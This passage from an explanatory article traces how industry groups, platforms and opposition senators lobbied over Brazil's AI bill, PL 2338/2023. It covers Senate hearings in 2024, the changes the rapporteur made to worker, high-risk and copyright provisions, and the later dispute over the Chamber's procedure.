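Lefèvre is not known to have commented on lobbying over the AI bill or over PL 2630/2020, the platform bill behind the dispute about Anatel. The arguments on record come from business groups, senators and members of the coalition. Shortly before the Senate committee's vote in December 2024, Brasil de Fato named the national industry confederation (CNI), Google and Meta among those resisting the AI bill, but did not report what the two companies objected to.

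### The case against the text

Industry set out its objections in most detail on 4 September 2024, at the committee's hearing on self-regulation. Senator Marcos Pontes, the committee's vice-chair, had requested the hearing and wanted a short law with a table that scored each risk from 1 to 5 for probability and for impact. Senado Federal's *Ata da 22ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial* (2024) lists five witnesses, none of them from Google, Meta or the coalition.

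Courtney Lang spoke for the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association in Washington. She suggested deleting Articles 5 and 6, which give rights to people affected by AI, and relying instead on the duties of those who develop high-risk systems. In her view, the risk usually arises when somebody puts a system to use, so it made little sense to attach rights to a system's whole life cycle. She also warned that companies might have to collect more personal data to honour the rights. That can happen, since a firm checking its recruitment software for racial bias may need to know the applicants' race. But this is a reason to take care over particular rights. Telling people that they are dealing with AI, for example, requires no extra data.

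Luis Fernando Prado, a lawyer, thought the bill was stricter than the European Union's AI Act in places because Brazil had copied the duties without the exceptions. He wanted exceptions for open-source systems and for systems still being tested, since companies ought to welcome the discovery of faults during testing. He also objected to publishing the conclusions of impact assessments, since attackers could exploit the weaknesses they revealed.

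Prado's most practical complaint was about paperwork. At the time, the bill required both the developer and the organisation using a system to make a preliminary risk assessment, document it and keep it for five years. Prado expected that nearly all software would soon contain AI and that a company would therefore need a whole department to assess its everyday tools. He predicted a huge cost but gave no figure. The assessment was optional by the time the Senate approved the bill, but it is unknown whether his testimony influenced the change.

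Christina Dias, a lawyer for CNI, feared that the bill would impose new duties on industrial systems that posed no risk to people, since many of them connect one machine to another and use no personal data. She wanted the law to apply only once a product reached the market, so that developers could write code without a regulator's supervision. She also proposed "regulated self-regulation", in which companies bring new problems to the regulator and the two adjust the rules as the technology changes.

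Dias said she strongly agreed with the other speakers, but the public was more sceptical. A woman from Rondônia asked how the bill would make self-regulation effective, and Dias answered that the regulator would be much closer to the way companies use AI. This was unlikely to reassure the coalition, which had seen Anatel's closeness to companies as a fault.

Ronaldo Lemos, of the research institute ITS Rio, who had helped create the Marco Civil, compared the AI bill to a football team made up entirely of defenders because it dealt with risk but had too little on training workers, preventing economic concentration or making Brazilian industry competitive. He pointed out that the government's own AI plan promoted AI in health care, while the bill classed much of health care as high-risk. He also thought the public had participated less than in the Marco Civil, and said the Senate had published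 the responses to its consultation only after a freedom-of-information request.

### What changed before the vote

The rapporteur, Senator Eduardo Gomes, presented a new version of the bill on 28 November 2024. In an opinion article for Brasil de Fato, Jonas Valente and Helena Martins, of the communication-rights group Diracom, wrote that the government had been quietly supporting a protective law but began to favour a weaker one when the economic and industry ministries joined the talks. They suspected that business had influenced those ministries but offered no direct evidence.

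The new version extended eligibility for simplified duties to innovation and research in industry, projects in the public interest, and projects that served industrial policy or helped to solve "Brazilian problems". Valente and Martins feared that many systems would escape the law's main obligations. The last category looks very wide, because a company selling recruitment software could claim to be helping to solve unemployment.

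Businesses also wanted the law to exclude development and testing. Data Privacy Brasil, a member of the coalition, objected in its *Nota pública sobre votação do projeto de lei de Inteligência Artificial* (2024) that this would exempt several stages of a system's development from basic commitments on impact assessment. The objection matters most for systems that learn from real people's data, since the data can be misused in a prototype before anyone sells the product. It matters less for a prototype that controls a machine in an empty workshop.

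Industry did worse on the list of high-risk uses. Dias had asked for an exhaustive list, so that companies would know which uses counted as high-risk. Lang had asked for clearer criteria and a six-month public consultation. Valente and Martins replied that a closed list would be out of date from the start. Gomes kept the provision that allows uses to be added, and it is in Article 15 of the approved text. The government's later bill included a duty to consult, which partly met Lang's request.

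CNI had more success against protections for workers. According to Valente and Martins, it had campaigned against them, and Gomes's November version dropped most of the rules in Article 58. The deleted rules included measures to reduce the risk of mass dismissals and a guarantee of human review for automated decisions about workers. At the September hearing, Dias had argued that professional training was the best protection against automation. Training may help someone find another job, but it doesn't help a delivery rider wrongly suspended by an app. Data Privacy Brasil called the changes a setback and cited workers' constitutional right to protection from automation.

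The outcome on recommendation systems, the software that chooses what people see on social media, is less clear. In the November version, Article 14, which listed high-risk uses, included a rule on algorithms that hold users' attention in potentially harmful ways. Data Privacy Brasil accused industry, including the platforms, of trying to remove it. Valente and Martins said that Bolsonaro's supporters were also attacking the duties on social networks. It is unconfirmed whether the rule survived. Article 77 does not settle the question because it covers only content moderation, and a platform can recommend a post it has never moderated.

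The last-minute changes on "information integrity", meaning the reliability and accuracy of information, came from opposition senators. Agência Brasil's report, republished by Brasil de Fato, describes a deal on 5 December between the government and the opposition. At the opposition's request, Gomes removed two provisions:

- a criterion for deciding whether a system was high-risk, which asked if it could endanger information integrity, freedom of expression, the democratic process or political pluralism;
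- Article 31, under which developers had to look for and reduce reasonably foreseeable risks to fundamental rights, the environment, information integrity, freedom of expression and access to information before selling a system.

Marcos Rogério, the opposition leader, said he was concerned that the provisions would harm freedom of expression. His concern is reasonable, because a regulator that can penalise a developer for unreliable information has some power over what people may say. But both provisions also listed freedom of expression as something to protect, and Article 31 covered much more than speech. The senators could have deleted the words about information integrity and kept the duty to look for risks to fundamental rights.

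Information integrity remained in the bill as one of its foundations. Randolfe Rodrigues, the government's leader in Congress, said the deal had removed a rather confusing provision without harming the principle. André Fernandes, who directs a law and technology institute in Recife that belongs to the coalition, thought the change weakened the text but might make little difference because the foundation remained. He was probably too optimistic, because a foundation can help a judge interpret the law but does not require developers to do anything. The coalition had made the same complaint about PL 21/2020.

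The companies' clearest defeat was on copyright. Data Privacy Brasil said they had tried to remove the whole chapter on authors' rights. Trade bodies including ABES, the software companies' association, warned that the chapter's requirements "could make AI development in Brazil unfeasible", according to the Brazilian technology news site Núcleo. In September, Prado had argued more carefully that developers need broad access to lawfully available works to make AI systems safe and accurate, and that equally strict rules might have prevented search engines from developing. But a search engine usually sends readers to the original work, while a chatbot can give them a substitute for it.

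Núcleo reported that Rodrigo Pacheco, the Senate's president and the bill's author, rejected all the amendments and the attempts to postpone the vote. The bill kept its protection for artists and journalists whose work AI systems use.

Data Privacy Brasil had supported Gomes's November report despite what the text had lost, and urged senators not to give in to further pressure. Fernandes told Brasil de Fato that the remaining controls were "partially sufficient". He said that many uses had left the high-risk category and that many binding rules had become "good practices", which a company can ignore.

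### How the companies lobbied

Google and Meta's arguments on the AI bill are hard to find partly because the sector lobbied indirectly. Núcleo reported that technology companies worked through associations, law firms and well-known lobbying groups, whereas they had opposed PL 2630 under their own names. A senator who hears from an association may not know which member wanted a particular change, or whether the other members cared about it.

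The companies also have large government-relations teams of their own. Agência Pública's *The block party* (2025) presents an investigation by Núcleo that identified 75 government-relations professionals working for 15 large technology companies. They deal with Congress and the executive in general, so the figure indicates the companies' resources but not how much effort they put into the AI bill.

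Most of the detailed evidence concerns PL 2630, which would have made platforms responsible for harm from disinformation and hate speech. *Brazil*, by SOMO, a Dutch organisation that studies multinational companies, describes heavy lobbying against that bill and against a law to protect children online. Agência Pública reported on a visit that Meta's senior management had approved and participants had to keep secret under a non-disclosure agreement. The outlet treated the visit as the culmination of an alliance between technology companies and lawmakers close to Bolsonaro.

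Sóstenes Cavalcante, who leads Bolsonaro's Liberal Party in the Chamber, told Agência Pública that his colleagues first met the companies to demand that they restore pages they had taken down. He said relations improved after PL 2630, which had shown who wanted to censor the companies and damage their business. The alliance might help explain why platforms and opposition politicians targeted the same parts of the AI bill. But it does not show that the companies were behind Rogério's objections, since he could have held his views on free speech without their help.

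### The dispute in the Chamber

The argument that regulation would hold back innovation came up again in the Chamber. Dias had made it most broadly in the Senate. She said that social rights cost money, which the state gets from jobs and taxes that depend on innovation, so a law that promised rights while killing innovation would defeat itself. She cited Articles 218 and 219 of the constitution, on science and technology.

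Valente and Martins dismissed this as an old argument against any rules for digital technology. Data Privacy Brasil said that respect for fundamental rights could attract investment, but its note gave no evidence. The innovation argument is strongest for the factory systems that worried CNI, since Brazil would gain little from regulating them. But a risk-based law can leave most of them alone and still regulate software that decides who gets a job. The two sides therefore disagree more about how many systems the high-risk rules should cover than about innovation in general.

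By the end of 2025 the coalition was also unhappy with the Chamber's procedure. On 10 December it published a letter to deputies, which 49 organisations signed, including Intervozes and Idec. Transparência Brasil's *Open letter* (2025) reproduces it. The coalition asked the rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, to release his text and allow time to study his changes to the Senate's version. Lemos had wanted more openness from the Senate for quite different reasons, so critics and supporters of the bill could agree on this point.

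The coalition complained that civil society had been given very little space in the debate. Only one woman and one representative of civil society took part in the first public hearing, on 10 June 2025, and there were no Black or Indigenous speakers. The coalition wanted each sector to have an equal or at least balanced number of speakers. It also said that police in several states had detained Black people on the basis of facial recognition systems with false-match rates above 90 percent. Without speakers from the affected communities, legislators were less likely to learn how such arrests happen.

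The letter also called for independent audits with civil society's participation, labels for synthetic content and specific rules for AI in criminal justice. On copyright, the coalition had moved still further from its 2022 position and now wanted fair payment for authors and some control over the use of their work. The signatories included screenwriters, composers, dubbing artists and digital artists, who stood to gain from such payment.

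By June 2026 the coalition still had no final text to examine, and the argument over copyright continued. Senado Notícias' *Marco legal da IA deve proteger jornalismo e direitos autorais, aponta debate* (2026) covered an August debate in which experts and government representatives wanted the law to protect journalism and authors without blocking innovation. Later that month, Ribeiro spoke of an opportunity in the digital economy that Brazil must not miss, PB Agora reported.

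After the elections, the Chamber passed a separate bill on large technology companies. Panho (2026), in *Câmara aprova regulação econômica das big techs*, reported on 3 December that deputies had approved economic regulation that could bring the companies under the authority of Cade, Brazil's competition agency. The bill now goes to the Senate. It may address some of the concentration that Lemos worried about, but it does not replace the rights and impact assessments in PL 2338/2023.
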